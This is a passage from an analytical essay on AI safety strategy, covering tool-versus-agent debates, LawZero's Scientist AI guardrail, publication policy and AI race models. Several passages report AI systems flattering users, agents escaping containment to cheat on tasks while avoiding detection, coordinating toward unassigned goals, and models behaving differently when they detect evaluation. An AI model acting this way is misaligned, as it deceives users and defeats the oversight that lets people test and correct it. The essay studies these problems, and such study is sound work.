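Most of the industry therefore turned out to be like Muehlhauser's seventh team. Karnofsky was wrong to expect tools to remain the normal form of AI, but he was right that very general abilities could come without an explicit goal written in mathematics, and that developers would improve their systems by trial and correction. Yudkowsky was right about the incentive to remove people from the process. He imagined a Friendly AI programmer who could read the equations and see what the AI would do, but a programmer can learn much less this way from a neural network, whose behaviour comes from automated training. Both men imagined software with separate parts that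 its designers understood, whereas nobody can find and delete an "execute" instruction in today's models.

Users also can't assume that a system is honest because it only answers questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with their users. They trace such problems to training, in which models that imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models rewarded for pleasing people learn to do so. Sycophancy is a mild version of the behaviour Yudkowsky described, in which a program selects answers for their effects.

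Agents have done worse. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection. They also coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents support Karnofsky's view that agents are the more dangerous kind of AI. There is less support for his charge that the Institute was making matters worse by promoting agents, because companies had ample commercial reasons to build them and didn't need a theory of Friendliness to get the idea.

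### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had made nearly the opposite complaint two years earlier. He led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Institute had helped to fund, and had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute. Commenters on his blog told him they hoped his work would fail so that it didn't kill everybody. In a 2010 essay, he attacked what he called the "Scary Idea", the belief that building advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race.

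Goertzel couldn't find a clear argument for this in the Institute's writings, so he put one together from four premises and answered each.

- **A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.** Goertzel found this reasonably plausible but wasn't convinced. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
- **Human values are so complex and fragile that an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.** He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms.
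- **A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level.** He accepted that one was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual.
- **A hard takeoff from an AGI without a proof of Friendliness would very probably be fatal.** He had no strong view of the odds, and thought people would learn what they depended on by experimenting with early AGIs.

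His answer about gradual progress has held up well, since people used several generations of weaker systems before the present ones. His answer about values is less persuasive. Human societies have survived many changes in values, but none gave complete control to a single mind with slightly wrong values. He could have questioned the example of a random mind more, because developers don't pick minds at random but train them on human writing. That training may make a system more humane, or it may only teach the system to sound humane.

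Goertzel's best point was that showing that something is possible doesn't show that it is likely. Even if each of the four premises had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%. But even a 6% risk would be appalling, so refuting the claim that the outcome is "highly likely" doesn't make it reasonable to go ahead.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about an idealised computer applies to a real machine only if current physics is right, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected, too, that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that came closer to being provably safe but would have needed an infeasible amount of computing power.

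Instead, he wanted researchers to build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from this work, and humanity would then choose together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He also thought delaying advanced AI would harm people, because it could cure diseases.

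Developers have followed the first part of this programme on an enormous scale, building early systems, studying them and finding faults that nobody had predicted in detail. They still lack a solid theory, and humanity has made no collective decision about what to do next. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems can now detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, a problem that neither Goertzel nor Karnofsky dealt with in his essay. This weakens learning by building, since a test gives much less feedback if the system behaves well only because it recognises the test.

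### Almost the right values

Karnofsky described the result of an unfriendly AI as the end of humanity "or worse". The worse possibility is what Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, calls a near miss. An AI with goals unrelated to people would probably kill them. An AI whose goals were almost human but lacked something essential might have a reason to keep people alive, or to create vast numbers of new minds. For example, it might value conscious life but not care whether that life was painful, or protect people from death without letting them refuse its protection.

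If a near miss can be worse than extinction, partial success can be worse than complete failure. Suppose a good future is worth +1, extinction is worth 0 and a near miss is worth −*k*. A team has a 30% chance of success and a 3% chance of a near miss, and otherwise causes extinction. Its attempt is better than certain extinction only if 0.30 is greater than 0.03*k*, which means the near miss must be less than ten times as bad as success is good. Now suppose further safety research raises the chance of success to 40% but doubles the chance of a near miss to 6%. The extra research improves the expected outcome only if *k* is below about 3.3.

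A small accident that OpenAI reported in 2019 shows how such an error could happen. A coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward for a language model that was learning from human ratings. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write almost nothing but fluent, sexually explicit text. A model that had learned nothing about what people dislike couldn't have found the worst answer so easily.

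Near misses may not deserve much weight, for several reasons. A powerful AI pursues its goal to an extreme, and the most efficient way to satisfy a slightly wrong goal may involve nothing that can suffer. A team that can get most human values right may also be able to notice what is missing, especially if it can still correct the AI after switching it on. The size of *k* depends on how much suffering it takes to outweigh a given amount of happiness, an ethical question on which people differ greatly. Nobody has a defensible basis for the 3% or the 6%.

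Even so, the worry is a reason to prefer less ambitious designs. A system that only predicts protein structures has no goal about human lives that could be slightly wrong. Designers can also keep an AI's goals narrow, avoid giving it a full list of what people love and hate, and check for sign errors. Careless developers too train their systems on human preferences and could produce a near miss without knowing what one is, so the worry does not show that they are safer.

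### Can anyone trust the team?

Wei Dai also asked whether anyone could trust the team itself to be sane. This matters more for a Friendly agent than for most inventions, because if a small group makes an irreversible decision for everybody, safety depends as much on the group's judgement as on its mathematics.

Karnofsky had looked for evidence of good judgement at the Institute and found little. He thought its staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational. He enjoyed their writings but thought these were no better evidence of rationality than a good essay about basketball is evidence that its author can play. A successful business, a prestigious award or a clear innovation would have impressed him more. He worried that people who overrated their own rationality would dismiss critics, hire people who already agreed with them and trust untested theories too much. He also mentioned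 that the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

A theft isn't evidence of insanity, and new managers were already making changes. Muehlhauser accepted the complaints about the Institute's past competence, and Karnofsky counted his doing so in its favour. But good bookkeeping wouldn't resolve Dai's question. Muehlhauser himself raised the possibility that the smartest and most careful researchers alive might not be smart enough, or that nobody would be altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI when they could build one that made them "king of the universe".

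Outside reviewers could help with both problems if they have the power to stop the project and don't all share the team's assumptions. A design that people can still correct needs less trust to begin with. Tools have this advantage whether or not their mathematics is any easier.

### LawZero and the Scientist AI

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing a "Scientist AI". The design resembles Karnofsky's tool but comes with some of the mathematics Yudkowsky had asked for. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested, meaning that it has no stake in what its predictions cause.

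The design starts with the training data, in which software would label measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts and almost everything else as somebody's claim. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why they wrote it, and a false belief is a better explanation than a flat Earth. A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might bear on a question, like the steps in a proof sketch. The predictor estimates the probability of each and uses them in its answer.

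The training has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may never reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. They can add any effects they later observe to the data for another training run, as ordinary facts to explain. The predictor would therefore get no reward for flattering users, whereas a chatbot trained on their approval can learn that flattery works.

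Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, separate code uses the predictor to estimate how much it would raise the chance of specified harms. If the increase is above a set threshold, the code blocks the answer or action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions,

chance of training a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either quantity for a working Scientist AI.

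*R* should be small because a major catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many related questions, which random errors rarely cause. *C* should be small because training contains no direct signal that favours harmful predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. The safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small in a large neural network, which is harder to establish than the inequality.

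Dai's warning about cryptography applies here too, because the proof could be correct while the definitions miss something. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, but they leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They also exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and inputs designed to manipulate the system. They specify what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

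Unlike the Institute's plan, though, this one can be tested in experiments before the world's safety depends on it. Bengio told Robert Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in April 2026 that LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also adapt existing open models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees.

By late 2026 LawZero had produced theory and some experiments, but not a usable Scientist AI. It lists a position paper on the dangers of agents, a non-technical overview of its design, and a study in which language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Its formal safety case followed in July 2026. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that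 monitors other companies' agents.

LawZero has more money than the Singularity Institute had in its early years. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which will also pay for computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

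Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents also shows how somebody could undo LawZero's design by turning its predictor into an agent. A user could list possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and have a short program carry out the one most likely to succeed. The predictor needs no goals of its own, because the user supplies one. A good predictor might even make a particularly dangerous agent in the wrong hands, since it would estimate the chance that a harmful plan would succeed as accurately as it would for a beneficial one.

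Bengio accepts much of this. He told Wiblin that LawZero itself intends to build an agent from the predictor, by asking it which actions would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes that modified training can give this agent the same kind of guarantee. The July 2026 safety case does not establish that, since it covers only the predictor and not agents built on top of it.

Bengio also doesn't think the mathematics can stop misuse. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, partly because he sees a way to prevent the accident. He wants international agreements and a coalition of countries to share control of the technology, so that no single company or government controls it.

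LawZero faces a more serious problem than the old claim that tools can't be intelligent enough to matter. If agents built from its predictor work as well as other agents, people can misuse them just as effectively. If they work less well, companies have little commercial reason to switch. Using the predictor only as a guardrail avoids the need to replace anyone's agents, but companies still have to install it, and it has to model those agents' plans well enough to predict the harm. That may require a model nearly as capable as the ones it monitors. According to Wiblin's account of the interview, training a Scientist AI at the level of the most capable systems would cost billions of dollars. That is several times what Canada and Germany have promised.

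## How can an outside group's safety work reach whoever builds AGI first?

LawZero's guardrail can prevent harm only if other companies install it, and the Singularity Institute would have had much the same problem with a finished theory of Friendliness. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, pointed out that the Institute was ahead on the theory because almost nobody else was working on it. That was no reason to expect it to be ahead in building an AGI.

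The AGI designs of the time, such as Goertzel's OpenCog, were big and messy. They combined whatever techniques seemed useful, and the parts might interact in ways nobody expected. Fox and Sotala thought a team working this way would finish well before a team that had to derive everything from theory.

People at the Institute had told Fox that safety had to be part of the design from the start, so working out Friendliness would also answer the main questions about how to build an AGI. Fox and Sotala doubted this. They compared the Institute's future design to AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly intelligent agent that researchers had implemented only as toy systems. In their view, a Friendly design would also need practical compromises, and a proof of the design's Friendliness would not cover the resulting machine. The Institute would then need the imperfect safety measures it dismissed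 when others suggested them.

They wanted at least a fallback. They preferred a 40% chance of finding a measure that would work 40% of the time to a 10% chance of finding a perfect theory that would ensure complete safety. The first option gives a 16% overall chance of success, compared with 10% for the second. Other teams could also use such a measure in the messy systems they were going to build anyway.

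Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas that he knew had no chance of working, though their inventors thought they had a 40% chance. He gave the example of an AI that modifies itself a billion times. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, they will almost certainly be corrupted. To keep the total risk to 10%, the risk from each change would have to be about one in ten billion. He thought a team content with "40% safety" would never examine its design closely enough to notice the problem.

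This argument is strong for an AI that rewrites itself a billion times with no one repairing it along the way. But Fox and Sotala had already accepted that improvised safety measures might be useless in a hard takeoff. They disputed that one was certain to follow the first AGI. So far they have been right about the messy methods, which produced today's leading systems. Progress has also been gradual.

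Someone at the Institute conceded in the discussion that its design probably wouldn't be ahead of others. An outside group without a lead can try to persuade the leading developers to build a safer design, which works only if those developers know how to build it. Or it can supply parts for the systems they are already building. Those parts then have to work in a design the group didn't choose. Yudkowsky compared adding Friendliness in this way to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm.

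### A hundred papers for ten million dollars

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), written by a couple of participants at a "Rationality Minicamp", tried to estimate the cost of persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously. It proposed a campaign to do this, mainly by paying for good papers in the journals those researchers read. Its model assumed that one randomly chosen researcher would have the insight that led to AGI, and that humanity would survive if that researcher was careful.

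The proposal's inputs were guesses: a 10% chance of an AI disaster, 100 good papers to win over 30% of researchers, and about $100,000 per paper, the cost of a graduate student for a year. With these inputs, the campaign would cost $10 million and lower the risk from 10% to 7%, a reduction of three in a billion per dollar. The proposal's estimate was a little over two lives saved per dollar, but with seven billion people alive, its inputs give 21.

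Yudkowsky objected that concern was easy to express ("you just put on a look of grave concern") and didn't give anyone the ability to build a safe AI. A researcher with a promising but dangerous design might have to abandon it and start on a much harder problem. If the researcher retired instead, the next person in line would destroy the world a little later. Another commenter pointed out that choosing the winner at random overstated the chance of a careful project winning, since careful projects would probably be slower.

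These objections lower the estimate, but the campaign would still be an excellent bargain. Suppose being careful halves a researcher's chance of finishing first, and only one careful researcher in five manages to make the AI safe. With 30% of researchers convinced, a careful one would finish first about 18% of the time, and the AI would be safe 3.5% of the time. The campaign would then save about 2.5 lives per dollar. The 30% figure deserves the most suspicion, because nobody had tested how many researchers a hundred papers would convince, or what those researchers would do differently.

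Researchers have since written far more than a hundred papers on AI safety, and the leading companies employ people to work on it, but the companies are still competing to build more powerful systems. The papers did more good by drawing academics to the problem. Another commenter had thought this more important than making AGI builders hesitate, because universities had far more clever people than the Institute could ever hire, and some of them might start working on the problem themselves.

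### What a developer will pay

Someone who wants developers to adopt a safety method has to consider the safety tax, which is the speed, money or performance a developer gives up by building safely. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, called this an "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk on the EA Forum. He credited it to Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*. On the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe a range of cases, from one where a developer gives up nothing for safety to one where a developer must choose between an unsafe system and no benefit from AI at all. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

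EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax as paying it and reducing it. Developers may pay because somebody persuades them, or because they agree to pay together so that nobody falls behind. Researchers can reduce the tax by making existing methods easier to align, or by advancing methods that are already easy to align.

Suppose a safety method costs $50 million and prevents accidents that would cost the company $20 million and everybody else $10 billion. A company that counts only its own losses will refuse it. If an outside group gets the cost down to $10 million, the same company will adopt it out of self-interest. Lowering the cost is probably the more promising approach for a group with no power over the company.

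Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety method that developers adopted for commercial reasons. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Christiano and other safety researchers helped to develop the method as a way of teaching AI systems goals that nobody could write down. It also made chatbots much more useful, so even companies with little interest in safety had good reason to use it.

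This success is awkward, though. By 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, was remarking that the method was changing the world and that people were hurriedly asking whether it had done any good. This kind of training is also one source of sycophancy. And since some of the method's developers already worked at leading laboratories, its adoption isn't good evidence that those laboratories will adopt an outsider's work.

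Logical induction is MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using the theory and weren't supposed to. Its purpose was to make a few people less confused about reasoning. It may have done that, but it gave developers nothing they could build into an AI system.

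A safety method with no alignment tax still has a drawback, because anything that improves a company's product also strengthens the company. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* gives this as one of its objections to working for DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, arguing that tools for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. Outsiders who give such tools away have the same problem. How much harm they do depends on capability spillover, the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more capable.

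### Can outsiders still contribute?

An outside group also has to understand the systems it is trying to make safe. The 2023 LessWrong question *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* raised this problem after OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work. Independent researchers might be studying obsolete models, so their results would fail on newer and larger ones. They might also spend months repeating safety work that a company had already done but not published.

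The first danger, that a safety tool won't work on a different model, exists even when the difference between models looks small. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network to explain how it produces its answers. Anthropic had found that a fairly minor change to a network's design made a significant difference to how easily people could interpret it. An outsider who doesn't know about a change like that could build a tool that works well on the models they study but not on the AGI developer's models.

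The person asking concluded that independent work was mostly ineffective and that safety groups should become AGI laboratories. That would give them models to study, but bring back the danger of adding another competitor. A more hopeful reply argued that there was still plenty of easy progress to make with toy models, small networks that take little compute to train, because questions such as how a network packs many features into limited space arise in networks of every size.

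Later evidence supports the reply, at least for interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a broad review of the field, had contributors from universities including MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv, from nonprofits such as METR and Timaeus, and from the interpretability company Goodfire. Outsiders evidently still help decide which problems the field works on. According to a note on the paper, at least one contributor did the work before joining Anthropic, so some of this knowledge also reaches companies through hiring.

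Researchers can also download open models and examine every part of them, as LawZero does when it adapts one for its experiments. This works well for faults that many models share, but is much less useful for a fault that appears only in a company's newest system or depends on how the company trained it. Outsiders can learn how a private model behaves by asking it questions through an ordinary account, but they can't see its internal activity or compare it with earlier stages of training. For that they need the company's permission, which may make them hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

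The 2023 question came with a proposal for a shared private research space. Independent researchers would sign agreements not to disclose what they learned or use it to compete, and in return several laboratories would show them unpublished work. Academics are the obvious recruits, but they need to publish, and every new member makes a leak more likely. A researcher called porby, who had suggested something similar, contacted possible users and found that the idea didn't solve a problem any of them had. The space might still prevent duplicated work, a problem researchers may not know they have.

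### Goertzel and Pitt's case for openness

Making everything public would remove the problem of access. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, favoured open development for this and other reasons. They called their preference intuitive and admitted there were arguments against it. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claimed to know what was best for everyone. They also argued that outside programmers would find errors in public code and that outside theorists could find flaws in the design.

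They also doubted that secrecy would keep an AGI out of the wrong hands. Somebody might corrupt the group's leaders or seize the project by force, or a member might defect with the code. They accepted that an open project carried its own risk, since terrorists could copy the code and build something terrible. They were somewhat reassured that terrorists had made little use of other dangerous public knowledge, apparently because few terrorists have the skill to turn it into working technology. But they said nobody understood this well enough to quantify it. Skill has since become a weaker barrier, because AI systems now write software for anyone who asks.

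Openness was part of a larger argument for building AGI early. According to this argument, the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022 or 2032, leaving time for ethical theory to keep up. Another reason to build early was the fear, which Yudkowsky had also expressed in 2001, that abundant computing power would let careless groups build AGI first by brute force.

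Goertzel and Pitt may be right that early systems are easier to supervise. But early work also produces ideas and software that careless groups can use when faster computers arrive, and if the code is open, they can use all of it. Goertzel and Pitt imagined a team building a cautious "AGI Nanny" while competing with a hastier team that had started from a copy of the same code.

### Bostrom on what openness does to a race

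Nick Bostrom examined openness more systematically in 2017 and was less enthusiastic. He thought it would probably speed up AI somewhat, but he worried more that it would narrow the gap between the leading developers. If making an otherwise finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead can't.

One of his footnotes contains a small model of who benefits. Suppose building an AI takes *k* separate ideas, and a team has the same independent chance, *p*, of finding each one in time. Its chance of finding them all is *p*ᵏ. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any one idea, a group of ten such researchers has a 65% chance, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. If the AI needs five ideas and everybody works in secret, the group succeeds about 12% of the time and the lone researcher once in 100,000 attempts.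 If four of the five ideas are public, the group's chance rises to 65% and the lone researcher's to 10%.

The group's advantage has shrunk from more than 10,000:1 to 6.5:1. That is encouraging for a small safety-focused developer, but every small careless developer gets the same help. The model also leaves out computing power. When everyone has the same ideas, whoever owns the most computers gains an advantage, and outside groups seldom own many.

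Bostrom thought outside critics might improve safety more than they improve capability. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because it soon becomes obvious when a system doesn't work. Outsiders may also be more altruistic than a company's own staff. Bostrom noted that an exceptionally altruistic group might have reason to exclude outsiders, but that most groups would probably believe they were exceptionally altruistic.

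He came to favour different rules for different kinds of information. Developers should share safety techniques as long as doing so reveals little else, and should be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Openness about what a system can do helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. For algorithms and code, timing matters a good deal. Releasing an idea now does little harm if it will be common knowledge long before AGI arrives, but releasing it shortly before AGI could deprive a careful leading developer of its chance to pause.

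### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, a policy Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default". The research was meant to produce clearer basic concepts for thinking about AI, and he thought nobody could predict where such concepts would lead.

Soares said MIRI's results might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and in his view, if MIRI's results were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to discovering machine-learning methods that can classify pictures of cats, though it doesn't classify them itself. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing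 them might speed up dangerous AI years later. Soares added that this risk mattered less if AGI was close, because there would be little time for anyone to build on the ideas.

Another of his reasons was that researchers who worried an idea might be dangerous tended to avoid having it. At closed retreats, they reported that they could think more freely. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed the physics into a few equations.

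The secrecy policy did little to bring MIRI's work to whoever builds AGI. MIRI accepted that its findings would have to reach developers eventually, and Soares mentioned sharing them with a well-intentioned, security-conscious project, but a project could hardly ask for results it had never heard of. Secrecy also made it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, which Soares considered a real drawback. MIRI's own staff reported that the policy helped them think more freely, but outsiders could not judge whether it produced better research. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute later turned from technical research towards policy and public outreach.

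### Should interpretability researchers publish?

The dispute was sharper over interpretability, because it was a growing field with results that other people wanted. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, praised the work and thought it was not yet close to making AI much more capable. But he expected that by the time researchers understood neural networks well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would also be stumbling on ways to make the networks more powerful. He wanted them to stop publishing before then, though they could still share results across organisations with people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

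In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) looked for evidence that interpretability research had already advanced AI capabilities. They found no case in which making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. But two recent papers on improving AI had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, a mechanism inside language models, as a main motivation, and the papers' authors confirmed this. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that they found so few examples mostly because researchers still understood little about how networks work. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers they consulted, thought alignment might require enough understanding to write by hand a program as good as the 2019 language model GPT-2. He expected anyone who understood that much to be able to build far stronger systems.

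One commenter on their post argued that publishing must help interpretability proportionally more than capabilities, because so many fewer people worked on it. Another answered that knowledge of neural networks doesn't divide neatly into a part for control and a part for power, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one part for reactors and another for bombs. Researchers might learn which use came first only years after publishing. This is also a problem for Soares's advice, which depends on noticing the dangerous moment before it has passed.

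The disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what success would look like. If interpretability needs one great insight, a small closed group might find it. The writer 1a3orn expected progress to look more like the history of the car, with thousands of people using the tools, complaining about them and making small repairs. On that view, secrecy would greatly slow progress. 1a3orn would accept AI arriving six months sooner if it meant developers could easily look inside their models and routinely did.

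This seems the better description of software tools, and it also matters for adoption, because a developer is more likely to use a tool that thousands of people have already debugged. It is less convincing for the deep theoretical results that worried Soares. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that developers might train their models to pass a published test for deception, which would leave other kinds of deception in place, so they wanted researchers to keep some tests unpublished.

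### When publication helps the careless

The careful newcomer from the earlier example would build an AI that fails 30% of the time, against 50% for its rivals. If its chance of being first is now 20%, the total risk is 46%. Suppose an outside group discovers something that would lower the failure rate of any developer who used it by 10 percentage points. If the group gives the result only to the careful developer, the total risk falls to 44%. If it publishes the result, and rivals who together hold half of the remaining 80% chance of being first also adopt it, the total risk falls to 40%.

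Now suppose the same paper also contains a trick that makes AI training faster. The rivals use the trick and ignore the rest, and the careful developer's chance of winning falls to 15%. The total risk is then 45.5%, higher than if the group had shared the result privately. Publishing would be less risky than sharing privately only if rivals with at least 18% of all rivals' combined chance of winning used the safety part.

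The group needs to know whether careless developers can use the useful part of the work without the safety part, and how much of a burden the safety part would be. If the two are inseparable, or the safety part adds almost no burden, even a careless developer ends up with a safer system. The group also needs to know how soon rivals would find the technique themselves. If they are a month away from it, secrecy delays them by a month. Sharing the work privately with a careful developer does little good if no such developer is close to building AGI first, or if the one chosen turns out to be no more careful than the rest.

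The group will have to guess at most of this. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest showing worrying results to a few trusted people first, and releasing low-risk work, such as another example of a known mechanism, straight away. They also warn against taking much comfort from a record of harmless papers, because a few discoveries have most of the impact and the next paper could contain a major breakthrough. Nobody can withdraw a paper once it is on the internet.

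## Does a new competitor make an AI race more dangerous?

Economists and political scientists have used models of AI races to work out when a newcomer would make its rivals more careless. In most of these models, each developer chooses how careful to be, given what it expects the others to do. Researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. They do this for two developers, then for three or more, and compare the risks.

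### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much of the later work extends or criticises. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' AIs do no harm.

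If *μ* is large, ability mostly decides the race, because capabilities differ by more than a team can gain by cutting safety. If *μ* is small, recklessness mostly decides it.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

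In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

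- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

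An extra team reduces what a team loses by cutting safety, without changing what it gains. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field.

With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero with two teams, but only to 60% with five.

### Knowing who is ahead

Teams usually know something about their own progress and their rivals'. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs only a large enough advantage to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it.

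Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then both its chance of success and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses 60% safety, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 20%.

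The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how rivals are doing is dangerous here because teams that learn the race is close cut safety heavily. A team that learns it has a huge lead can't make up for this, since it can't be more than completely safe.

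More teams generally mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) questioned the model's assumptions that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause harm. In their own two-developer model, a lead only improves the odds of winning. Learning about a rival can make this race safer, because developers who find they are far apart compete less, though those who find they are close still cut corners. The researchers found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads were highly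 decisive. In races where chance mattered more, public knowledge was often safer.

They also found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to the overall risk. Losers tend to be the weaker developers, which take fewer precautions, and each developer is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

In a race where everyone knows each competitor's position, the effect of a newcomer depends on where it joins. If it is far behind, the leader can ignore it. But if the leader is 0.6 ahead of the runner-up and an equally competitive newcomer joins 0.2 behind the leader, the leader's safety in the original model drops from 60% to 20%.

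Sharing the research itself is different from sharing news about who is ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled laboratories that immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable. In this model, no laboratory can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, laboratories would publish late and keep some results private, so part of the race would remain.

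### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team trades safety for speed but has no budget to divide between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to divide between the two. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases total spending on speed and makes catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives.

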